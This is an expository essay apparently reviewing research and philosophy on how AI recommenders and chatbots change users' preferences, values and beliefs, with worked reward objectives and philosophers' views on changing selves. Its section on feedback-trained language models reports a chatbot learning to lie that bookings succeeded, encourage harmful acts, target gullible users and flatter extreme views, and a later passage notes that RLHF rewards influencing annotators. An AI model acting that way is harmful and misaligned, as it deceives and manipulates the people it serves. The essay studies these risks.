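Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used a smaller simulation. A system makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. When the system shows users a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they call their version greatly simplified.

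The system learned its policy with Q-learning, which in a problem this small provably approaches the best policy. With left-wing and right-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run testing the user's reactions. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side.

Suppose that eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 40% to the limit of 75%. A system that showed only left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing eight right-wing posts and then 22 left-wing ones would get 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3.

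Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned a different policy had recommendations had no effect on opinions. They infer the exploitation from the pattern of recommendations. The centrist user provides a partial check on this inference, because recommendations had no discernible effect on that user's opinions and the system followed the user's initial tastes. The three phases also appeared with users who were not part of the system's training.

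A simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten steps and then stayed with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training arrived at the polarising policy even though it earned little more. The result also suggests that, at least in this simulated world, a company could give up that policy without losing much reward.

### Language models trained on users' approval

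Recommender systems can only select content, whereas a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered four kinds of use.

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use.
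- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers had specified that users who went ahead would enjoy it and give higher ratings, which they call unrealistic.
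- On political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the user's views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. No long horizon was necessary, since each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it to those users and to behave properly with the rest. It could tell them apart because the researchers had described some users in their backgrounds as gullible or overdependent and others as independent. Companies that test a chatbot on typical users could miss such behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in safety training and using other language models to filter out bad conversations. Both measures helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

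The experiment is now two years old and used a small model. It is stronger evidence about feedback than about users' values. The lies about bookings gave users false beliefs, and the political answers flattered opinions that users already had. The experiment did not track any simulated user's values after a conversation ended.

### An assistant that holds people to their past

More recent work simulates whole populations. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a point V in a space of 60 dimensions, and the assistant keeps a running estimate M of them. A third point, E, stands for the values that work best in current social conditions, and it moves over time. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, the model says that at each step

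change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast people learn from their surroundings, λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate, and α is how strongly it pulls people towards that estimate. The paper calls α "alignment strength", on the assumption that people trust a well-aligned assistant more and so let it influence them more.

If E moves steadily at speed v, each person's values end up trailing behind it by a distance of

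v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's default values of v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.04 when the assistant has no influence, 0.08 at the default influence of α = 0.1, and 0.24 at α = 0.5. Faster updating shrinks the gap, to 0.08 when α and λ are both 0.5. In simulations of a sudden change in social conditions, people with strongly influential assistants stayed far from the new E and kept using them because the assistants still matched their outdated values.

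The assistants in the model cause lock-in without any incentive to influence people. They don't maximise anything, and they hold people back only because their estimates are out of date. But the conclusion that more influence is always worse depends on assuming that an assistant can only pull people towards their past. An assistant that also informed people about new conditions could speed up their adjustment. The model also assumes that moving towards E is good for people, although Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

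### Beliefs and moral judgements

In real people, the longest-lasting effects are on beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This effect is in the opposite direction to Bob's conversion. The experiments are good evidence that AI systems can change what people think is true, which may change their choices without changing their values.

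In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After 14 to 16 days, 47 participants rated the scenarios again.

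| Conversation | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Both kinds of persuasion had a significant effect that was still present two weeks later. The abstract describes the effects as growing over that time, but the differences between the last two columns were not significant. Ratings of how much punishment the acts deserved showed no consistent change.

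The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which complicates the results. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been a more direct safeguard. The neutral conversations involved neither persuasion nor moral discussion, so comparing them with the persuasive ones doesn't separate the effect of persuasion from that of thinking harder about a scenario, which might also have changed people's ratings.

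The participants rated the same few scenarios each time, so the study is better evidence of lasting changes in opinions about particular cases than of changes in moral values, which the title refers to. For example, a person who becomes more lenient about the manager may care about fairness as much as before but have thought of a possible excuse.

### Values within a single session

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly. They randomly assigned 200 adults in the United States to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text, with 50 people in each group. In three rounds, participants read about someone's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire. Only the second round involved AI. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions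 named no values.

The main outcome was how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as security and concern for others. Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), a small to medium effect. All three chatbots moved people in a similar direction.

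One task later in the same session, the chatbot groups' shifts differed from those of the readers, the comparison group, by only −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none of these differences was significant. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the readers' scores had risen by 0.11, so part of the gap closed because the readers' scores rose. With groups of this size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 points, so they could have missed a smaller lasting effect.

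In Dietrich and List's terms, the conversation may have made personal considerations salient for a few minutes. Rahman and colleagues likewise distinguish the values that are active during a judgement from a person's underlying ranking, which usually changes over years. But a temporary shift matters if someone makes a lasting decision during it, such as accepting a job in another city. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may explain some of the effect.

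### Choosing between people and AI

An AI system might also change how much people want to use it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI system or another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person.

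The group sizes in the paper's statistical tests make it possible to work out what each group had chosen beforehand.

| Assigned partner | People | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another person | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share choosing AI rose by about 2 percentage points after a conversation with AI and fell by about 17 after a conversation with a person. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently, but it suggests that most of the difference came from people who talked with a stranger and became more willing to do so again. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show how much AI alone changed anyone's choice.

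These are stated choices, and people's beliefs about AI and human listeners may explain them. After talking with AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected, and after talking with a person, they found that person less judgmental than expected. Someone who wants a kind and patient listener can learn this and switch between AI and a person without changing what they want.

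The researchers also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. A month of use is closer to ordinary life than a single chat, so the result is less likely to be a passing impression. However, no group went without ChatGPT for comparison, and the final survey came at the end of the month, too early to show whether the preference would outlast the daily conversations.

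### Feeds that learn while the user does

Experiments on personalised feeds face an extra difficulty because the system is learning at the same time as the user. Suppose a platform shows someone more gardening videos for a month, and afterwards that person still watches more of them. They may have come to like gardening, or they may have liked it all along and the platform had rarely shown them any. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how the system learns from the user's responses to the temporary change and then keeps its recommendations different, so the long-run effect comes from an update to the feed.

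Click records from the platform can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to measure the person's tastes outside the platform, or give everyone the same feed again after the experiment. Platforms control access to such experiments, and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists platform policies and short observation periods among the main limits on this research. Simulations avoid those limits, but they require additional assumptions about the user.

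### What would establish a lasting change in values

To test whether the agent's action A_t changes a person's later values, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different systems and include at least two comparison groups. One group would not use the AI system. The other would spend the same time on the same subject without AI, for example by writing about it or discussing it with a person.

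Some recent trials have part of this design. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI system, or to none. Those with AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. Comparing the three systems isolates the effect of flattery, but the group without AI only completed surveys, so it also missed 12 sessions of thinking about personal problems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with the companion chatbot Replika to three weeks of word games, and the researchers checked four weeks later whether people were still using what they had been given. Continued use is a useful measure of habit, but it doesn't show whether people value what they are using.

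Researchers would have to measure values broadly, including on subjects outside the conversations. They would also need to measure beliefs and mood, and check whether any change in values remained after they corrected false beliefs and asked again on different days. To study what people want from AI, they should ask about AI in general. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants rated their ideal assistant before the experiment, on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Repeating those ratings months later could distinguish a new preference from a fondness for one product.

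Researchers should follow up months after the conversations end, and should take several measurements beforehand to show how much people's answers vary anyway. It is at least possible to detect lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment without AI in which a single 30-minute exercise still affected people's reported values four weeks later.

Such a study would also have to be large. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is about 100 people per group for an effect of 0.4 and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1, with more needed in either case if some drop out. Measuring the same people before and after reduces the number needed.

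Even a clear result would show only that the system can change values. To learn whether training had led it to do so, researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of the same system, one trained for immediate approval and the other for months of continued use. If the second version changed people's values more, and those changes led them to use it more, that would be evidence of the kind of influence that the simulated recommenders learned.

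## Serving the preferences held at one time

Whether training leads a system to change people's preferences depends partly on whose ratings the training counts. To get a single total from a DR-MDP, the simplest approach is to rate each step by one preference state:

R_?(S_1, A_1, S_2) + R_?(S_2, A_2, S_3) + … + R_?(S_H, A_H, S_{H+1})

The designer has to replace each question mark with the person's state at that step, at the start, or at the end, or with a state that the designer considers correct.

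Designers rarely choose explicitly which moment's preferences a system will serve. Carroll and colleagues argue that this depends instead on how a company collects feedback. The learned reward function reflects people's preferences at the time if they rate each step as it happens, and their preferences at the end if they rate a whole run after it finishes. The argument assumes that the system's observations reveal which preference state a person is in, that people in the same state change in the same ways, and that training covers all the relevant situations. Where these assumptions fail, the learned function mixes ratings from different people in different states, in proportions nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a mixture would happen to strike the right balance, so they consider their matches between training practices and objectives favourable interpretations.

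### Ratings at the time

The real-time objective uses the person's current preferences at every step:

R_{θ_1}(S_1, A_1, S_2) + R_{θ_2}(S_2, A_2, S_3) + … + R_{θ_H}(S_H, A_H, S_{H+1})

Serving the preferences a person holds at each moment is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because their reward at each step is usually a click or some other engagement, which depends on what the user wants just then. A chatbot trained to maximise the sum of a user's approval of each reply in a conversation would also come close. TAMER, a method in which a person watches a robot and rates its actions as it performs them, fits less closely because the person is usually judging behaviour from the outside, not their own dealings with the system.

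Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Over two steps, never showing him conspiracy theories earns 10 + 10 = 20, and always showing them earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so converting him earns more. Bob in his natural state also objects to the second and third showings, but the total leaves out this objection because he is no longer in that state when they happen.

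The cooking game is another example. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so someone who cares only about onions gets a bonus of 3 per soup, and someone who cares only about plates gets 1. If the person starts out caring only about plates, the robot can raise the real-time total by blocking the plates until the person gives up and carries onions, which they then come to like.

### One step at a time

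The myopic objective also uses current preferences, but at each step t the agent maximises only

R_{θ_t}(S_t, A_t, S_{t+1})

This is the objective of a short-sighted system, which gains nothing from better ratings later. Carroll and colleagues note that most recommender systems in use are short-sighted, at least on the surface, since a metric such as session length can also depend on what the user does later. Standard RLHF for chatbots is also short-sighted if each reply counts as one step, because training usually rewards only the next reply.

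The system never influences natural Bob, whether the run lasts two steps or three. But if Bob is already influenced when he starts using the system, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, which keeps him influenced even though the system doesn't plan for that effect.

### Initial preferences and Derek's ambition

The initial-reward objective rates every step by the preferences that the person had at the start:

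R_{θ_1}(S_1, A_1, S_2) + R_{θ_1}(S_2, A_2, S_3) + … + R_{θ_1}(S_H, A_H, S_{H+1})

Later preferences don't count towards the total, so the agent might seem to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues associate this objective with one interpretation of reward modelling, in which designers first learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train a system to maximise it. Reward modelling matches the objective if the designers learn a user's preferences once, before the system has affected them, and then train over long simulated conversations. If they collect feedback differently, reward modelling can resemble almost any of the objectives. Methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations also roughly match this objective, provided that giving a demonstration doesn't change what the person wants.

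The objective works well for natural Bob. Leaving him alone earns 20 over two steps and 30 over three, while always showing him conspiracy theories earns −200 and −300.

This approach does worse for Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does not pursue this ambition on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it. Carroll and colleagues adapted the case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek rates each step at −10 once he is an unhappy poet. The other numbers here are illustrative.

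| | Step spent as a poet | Any other step |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Derek's rating | 10 | 0 |
| Unhappy Derek's rating | −10 | 0 |

Suppose that encouraging Derek at one step makes him an unhappy poet at the next. Without further encouragement, he gives up poetry and his old ambition returns. If the assistant always encourages him over five steps, he is a poet from step 2 to step 5. By his initial ratings, this is worth 4 × 10 = 40, and leaving him alone is worth 0, so the assistant encourages him throughout. By the ratings he would give while he is a poet, the same life is worth 4 × (−10) = −40.

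Serving Derek's initial preferences thus causes him to lose them. His unhappiness contributes nothing to the assistant's total, so the best policy would be the same even if he rated each step as a poet at −1,000. The total would still be 40 if he could be a poet and keep his ambition. The change in his preferences is therefore a side effect, and the assistant has an influence incentive but no control incentive.

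One could defend the assistant, since Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and people accept hardship for a vocation. Carroll and colleagues consider the outcome undesirable, but acknowledge that readers may judge their examples differently. The defence weakens the longer the assistant continues, because from step 2 onwards Derek no longer wants the life it is urging on him.

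An agent can avoid some of this by updating its target as the person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues point out that an agent that replans at every step, using the person's current preferences to rate all the steps ahead, is essentially the TI-ignoring agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. If it looks at least two steps ahead, such an agent would encourage Derek while he is ambitious, stop once he is unhappy, and start again when his ambition returns. Derek would keep taking up poetry and dropping it, so over five steps he would be a poet at steps 2 and 4, for a total of −20 by the ratings he held at each step. This is better than −40 but still worse than being left alone.

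### Lock-in and retraining

The initial objective can also keep people's preferences from changing, an effect called lock-in. Suppose Bob is already influenced when the designers learn his ratings. Always showing him conspiracy theories is then worth 200 over two steps and 300 over three, so the system does so. If it left him alone, he would return to his natural state after one step. Even if he returned to that state by chance, the best policy would be to influence him again, although he would rate that step at −100.

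Writers on the long-term future use "value lock-in" to describe how advanced AI might fix the values of whole societies in place. Carroll and colleagues apply the term to one person interacting with a system over time. In their example, a therapy chatbot's user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to serve those initial preferences may encourage the patterns, even if the user would have come to question them.

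A company could retrain the reward model from time to time, but this would not necessarily free users from the system's influence. When the company asks Bob for new ratings, he is still influenced by the conspiracy theories the system has been showing him. He gives the same answers as before, so the new reward model is the same as the old one.

Retraining helps only if something else changes Bob's preferences before the company asks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob has a 5% chance of ending up in his natural state after each showing, and that the next showing usually converts him back. The company would then find him in his natural state about once every 20 retrainings. It would learn a reward function that leads the system to leave him alone only at those retrainings. If it updated the model before every step, the system would stop the first time he returned to his natural state.

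The company could instead switch the system off for one step and then ask. This would work for Bob, who recovers immediately, but a real change of opinion might outlast any practical pause. The company would also be trusting Bob's answers after a pause more than his answers before it, and the initial objective gives no basis for doing so.

### Final preferences

The final-reward objective rates the whole run by the preferences that the person has when it ends:

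R_{θ_{H+1}}(S_1, A_1, S_2) + R_{θ_{H+1}}(S_2, A_2, S_3) + … + R_{θ_{H+1}}(S_H, A_H, S_{H+1})

The case for serving a person's later preferences is that people often refine what they want with experience and judge better in hindsight. For example, a student may see the value of a hard course only after finishing it.

Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to RLHF, in which people judge outputs after seeing them. In the original method, people watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The analogy fits this method if each clip shows a complete run. For a chatbot, each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step. The annotator's opinion may shift while reading, and they judge the whole reply by the opinion they have at the end. Carroll and colleagues admit that treating this shift as preference change stretches the idea. The analogy also assumes that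 annotators start each comparison in the same state.

Standard RLHF resembles the final objective if a step is a token, and the myopic objective if a step is a whole reply. In either case, the chatbot can gain by influencing the annotator before they choose, for example by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. The annotator may be a paid worker who never uses the chatbot, so training may give the chatbot an incentive to influence someone other than the person it will later serve.

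Under the final objective, the system's last action determines which of Bob's ratings count. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, influenced Bob rates the whole run, for a total of 200 over two steps or 300 over three. If it never shows them, natural Bob rates the run, for a total of 20 or 30. Showing him the theories is best even at a horizon of one, where it scores 100 instead of 10. The final objective leaves out natural Bob's −100 rating of the first step, which later ratings would have to make up for under the real-time objective.

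An agent judged by a person's final preferences may influence them only to get a higher rating. This happens with the person who has stern and generous preference states and in both would rather the agent did nothing. If the agent does nothing for all three steps, the person stays stern and rates the run at 15. If it does nothing twice and influences them at the last step, they become generous and rate the run at 25 + 25 + 20 = 70. The agent therefore influences them, even though doing nothing throughout rates higher under both the stern preferences (15 against 10) and the generous ones (75 against 70).

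*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* identifies a similar problem in agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. It calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent can push it towards a reward function that the agent prefers. An agent with a riggable learning process may follow a policy that is certain to lower its reward under every reward function it is considering.

The objective also gives an odd result for Derek. Over five steps, the best policy is to encourage him at the first four and stop at the fifth. He is a poet from step 2 to step 5 and dislikes all of it. Then he gives up poetry, his ambition returns, and he rates those four steps at 10 each. The example assumes that he forgets what the life was like, or that remembering it doesn't affect his ambition. A real Derek might be wiser, but hindsight improves people's judgement only if they learn from what happened,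 and the objective doesn't require them to.

### A preference state chosen as correct

A designer who believes that one preference state is the right one can use it throughout. If θ† stands for the chosen state, the privileged-reward objective is

R_{θ†}(S_1, A_1, S_2) + R_{θ†}(S_2, A_2, S_3) + … + R_{θ†}(S_H, A_H, S_{H+1})

The formula allows the person's preferences to change, although it resembles the older model with its fixed θ*. Bob's preferences can change by any amount while the designer continues to use natural Bob's ratings. The chosen state may be one that the person could never reach. Carroll and colleagues include methods that try to remove cognitive biases from people's feedback, as well as proposals to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

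For Bob, the best policy at both horizons is to leave him alone if the objective uses natural Bob's ratings, and always to show him conspiracy theories if it uses influenced Bob's ratings. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if the designer picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour. The contrast between Bob and Diana suggests that such a function is hard to find for a general assistant.

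The person may also stop holding the preferences the designer chose. If the designer decides that ambitious Derek is right, the assistant makes him a poet, and he then loses that ambition. A designer who is sure of the choice may accept this, but one who chose Derek's ambition because it was what he wanted has less reason to, since he no longer wants it.

### How the objectives compare

The table gives the best policy under each objective when Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts out ambitious and a reader starts out trusting the recommender system. Derek's column assumes a horizon of at least two. The clickbait column covers ten steps and uses the ratings given earlier for that example.

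| Objective | Bob, two steps | Bob, three steps | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Leave alone | Convert | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Leave alone | Indifferent | Clickbait first, then news |
| Initial | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage | Always clickbait |
| Final | Convert | Convert | Encourage, then stop at the last step | Always news |
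| Privileged: natural, ambitious or trusting state | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage | Always clickbait |
| Privileged: influenced, unhappy or disillusioned state | Convert | Convert | Leave alone | Always news |

Encouraging Derek and not encouraging him are equally good under the myopic objective because, with these numbers, encouragement affects only the next step. Carroll and colleagues list encouragement here because, when several policies are optimal, they list the one that seems least desirable.

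Under the initial objective, the system continues to show clickbait after the reader has lost trust, because clickbait is still scored at the trusting reader's rating of 3. The final objective does best in this column. After ten pieces of ordinary news, the reader is still trusting and rates the run at 20, while after even one piece of clickbait the reader is disillusioned and rates it at 9 or less.

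Carroll and colleagues would leave Bob and Derek alone and would mostly show the reader news. To get these results from a privileged objective, a designer would need to use Bob's ratings from before any influence, but Derek's and the reader's from after it. No objective that always uses the earlier ratings, or always the later ones, gives all three results. These three invented cases show that no such objective is safe to apply everywhere, though they can't show that every one will fail in practice.

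### In defence of ratings at the time

A supporter of the real-time objective could accept the result for Bob. If the ratings are right, conversion puts him through one bad step, and afterwards he rates each step at 100 instead of 10. Denying him this because his earlier self disapproved could seem paternalistic.

The defence relies on two premises. One is that the value of a run is the sum of the ratings at each step. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 then give a run the same value as ratings of 3, 2 and 1, although someone might prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse. Carroll and colleagues don't pursue this objection, because the other objectives they compare also rely on sums.

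The other premise is that the ratings of different selves are comparable, so that influenced Bob's 100 is worth ten times natural Bob's 10. Suppose instead that influenced Bob uses bigger numbers for the same degree of satisfaction, and that his ratings should be divided by ten. Always showing him conspiracy theories over H steps then earns

−100 + 10(H − 1) = 10H − 110

Leaving Bob alone earns 10H, so converting him is 110 points worse at every horizon. The case for converting him therefore depends on how the ratings of his two selves are scaled against each other. The final objective has the same weakness, because it rates different policies by the different preferences they lead to. The initial, myopic and privileged objectives avoid it, because each choice under them compares ratings from only one preference state.

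Even if both premises are true, the ratings must also be accurate. A supporter might argue that if conversion were that bad, natural Bob would have rated it lower than −100, and lower still if it would last longer. He would have to rate the first showing below −170 to prevent conversion over three steps, and below −800 to prevent it over ten.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets natural Bob choose his rating strategically, like a voter who exaggerates to get the result they want. If natural Bob may do this, so may influenced Bob. Suppose that, over three steps, natural Bob lowers his rating of the first showing to −200. Conversion is then worth −200 + 100 + 100 = 0, less than the 30 from leaving him alone. Influenced Bob can respond by raising his rating from 100 to 120, which makes conversion worth 40. Natural Bob can then lower his rating again, and the two ratings keep moving apart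 without settling.

Natural Bob could also give a lower rating without exaggerating. He values each of the three showings at −100, so he might include all of them in his rating of the first, for a total of −300. Conversion would then be worth −300 + 200 = −100, and the system would not convert him. But he would be judging steps that influenced Bob lives through, and the real-time objective was appealing because it let only the person living through a moment judge it.

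## Philosophical accounts of choosing for a person who will change

Philosophers debated whether an earlier self may judge the life of a later self long before anyone asked this about AI systems. Most of them considered people deciding for themselves, for instance whether to marry, change career or have a child. Their theories offer ways to choose between Bob's ratings or combine them, though an AI system that applied them would be deciding for someone else.

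### Parfit on past and future desires

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines a version of the self-interest theory in which people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil all of their own desires throughout their lives. They may ignore other people's desires, but not their own future ones. The rival present-aim theory bases reasons on what a person wants or values now.

Suppose someone gives money for fifty years to help save Venice. Their strongest desire is for the city to survive and for them to be one of its saviours. Then they develop a new passion and stop caring about Venice. If a person's desires count equally whenever they occur, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, it may be irrational for the donor to stop giving, even though they have no wish to continue and never will again. Few people would accept this conclusion, but a self-interest theorist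 who ignores past desires because they are past must explain why future desires count, since they are not present either.

The theorist could point out that some desires are conditional on the person still having them later. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like it then. The donor, by contrast, wanted Venice saved even if they later stopped caring.

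Another defence is that people may ignore a desire they lost by changing their mind about what is worthwhile. Parfit finds this plausible, but the same reasoning applies to future desires. He uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and wealth in twenty years. If the young man may ignore past ideals that he now rejects, he may also ignore future ideals that he now thinks worthless. People can also lose a desire without such a change of mind. Parfit most wanted to be a poet from the age of 7 to 24, and he lost this desire without deciding that poetry mattered less.

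Parfit concludes that the self-interest theory is an unstable middle position. Arguments for giving equal weight to one's desires at all times also support giving weight to other people's desires, and arguments for favouring one's own desires also support favouring present ones. When desires rest on ideals, people should act on the ideals they hold now. They can still learn from their future selves, but someone who foresees adopting a particular view and believes it will be wiser has in effect already adopted it.

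The philosopher Christine Korsgaard answers that people must choose among their conflicting desires, and that to do this they need a principle they regard as their own. In her view, this practical need makes a person one agent, whichever metaphysical theory of personal identity is true. A defender of Parfit could reply that someone who acts as one agent can still wonder how much weight their principle should give to desires they will have in twenty years.

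Under Parfit's conclusion, natural Bob could refuse conspiracy theories and influenced Bob could seek them out, each according to his own ideals. The conclusion doesn't settle which of them a third party should serve.

### Brandt's doubt about maximising satisfaction

The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that once desires change, the instruction to maximise the satisfaction of a person's desires has no clear meaning. A desire held at one time can concern another time, and a person's desires at different times can conflict over the same event. Adding them up requires a rule about which ones count. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt gives the example of a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Hardly anyone would plan the man's life around that wish. But a rule that counts only the desires a person has when the event occurs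 also has odd results, such as requiring us to call a priest for a lifelong atheist who becomes frightened on his deathbed and asks for one. Brandt thought that someone who wants to benefit another person should aim at that person's happiness instead.

In later work, Brandt suggested that one could ignore the atheist's last wish because it is not "ideal". In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) objects that Brandt also gives no weight to past values, so ignoring the wish would leave nothing to guide the decision. Pettigrew thinks that the atheist's values haven't changed at all, and that he is tempted to act against them because he is terrified.

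Pettigrew argues, by analogy with a case involving two people, that people may give some weight to the wishes of a past self whose sacrifices benefited them. In the case, Roshni's grandmother gave up much of her own life to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. After her grandmother's death, Roshni is leaning slightly against going, but goes partly for her grandmother's sake, which seems a perfectly good reason.

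Brandt could reply that people may choose a weight, but that this does not show that "maximise satisfaction" had a definite meaning before they chose one. Pettigrew's theory is consistent with this reply, since it gives no answer until someone has set the weights.

### Bykvist on the life a person actually leads

*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) discusses a person who is considering marriage and knows that they will prefer whichever life they don't choose. Their ratings might be as follows, using invented numbers.

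| | Rating of married life | Rating of unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | 4 | 6 |
| If they stay unmarried | 9 | 7 |

In each row, the person prefers the choice they did not make, so they cannot decide by asking which choice they would endorse afterwards. Bykvist starts from the premise that preferences matter to prudence, meaning what is good for the person. He concludes that how people feel about a life while they are leading it counts, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. The person should therefore compare 4 with 7 and stay unmarried.

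Pettigrew supports a similar comparison with an example about taste. On one menu, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats lemon sorbet. On the other, the diner takes a pill that makes them hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and then eats chocolate ice cream. The first menu is clearly better, although the diner will wish the sorbet were chocolate.

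A rule that considers only the life a person will lead ignores their present values. Pettigrew makes this objection to a related theory, which would have people do anything to change their values if the new ones were easier to satisfy. Bykvist could reply that he is concerned with what is good for a person, and that someone may flourish in a life they now dread. This reply works better for marriage than for Bob's conversion, which the rule would recommend if his ratings of 100 and 10 really were on the same scale.

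In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist also warns of incoherence if preferences determine which life is better for someone while desires determine how good each life is. In each row of the table, the person prefers the life they are not leading, yet the ratings of 4 and 7 rank one life above the other.

### Paul on experiences that cannot be imagined

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that people cannot always know how they would rate each life they could choose. An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes the person's values. Having a child may be transformative in both ways.

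This causes trouble for the standard rule of rational choice, which *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) states as maximising

V(A) = Σ p(S) U(A, S)

where p(S) is the probability the person gives to a state of the world S, and U(A, S) is the value for them of doing A in that state. Paul argues that the value of becoming a parent depends largely on what it is like. Someone without children can't know this, so they cannot fill in U and cannot use the rule in the usual way. Paul suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what that life would be like and who they would become.

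Critics answer that people can treat their own future values as uncertain facts. Suppose that, among people similar to the chooser, 70% come to rate parenthood at 10 and 30% at −5, while remaining childless is worth 3. The expected value of parenthood is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, so someone maximizing expected value would choose it. Paul replies that a person who makes such a decision from statistics about others is alienated from it, because the choice no longer comes from their own view of their life. This objection doesn't dispute the calculation, but it gives people a reason not to settle the choice that way.

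### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves who must make a joint decision. Each self rates the whole outcome, including the parts of it that other selves live through. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum

w_past × u_past + w_present × u_present + w_future × u_future

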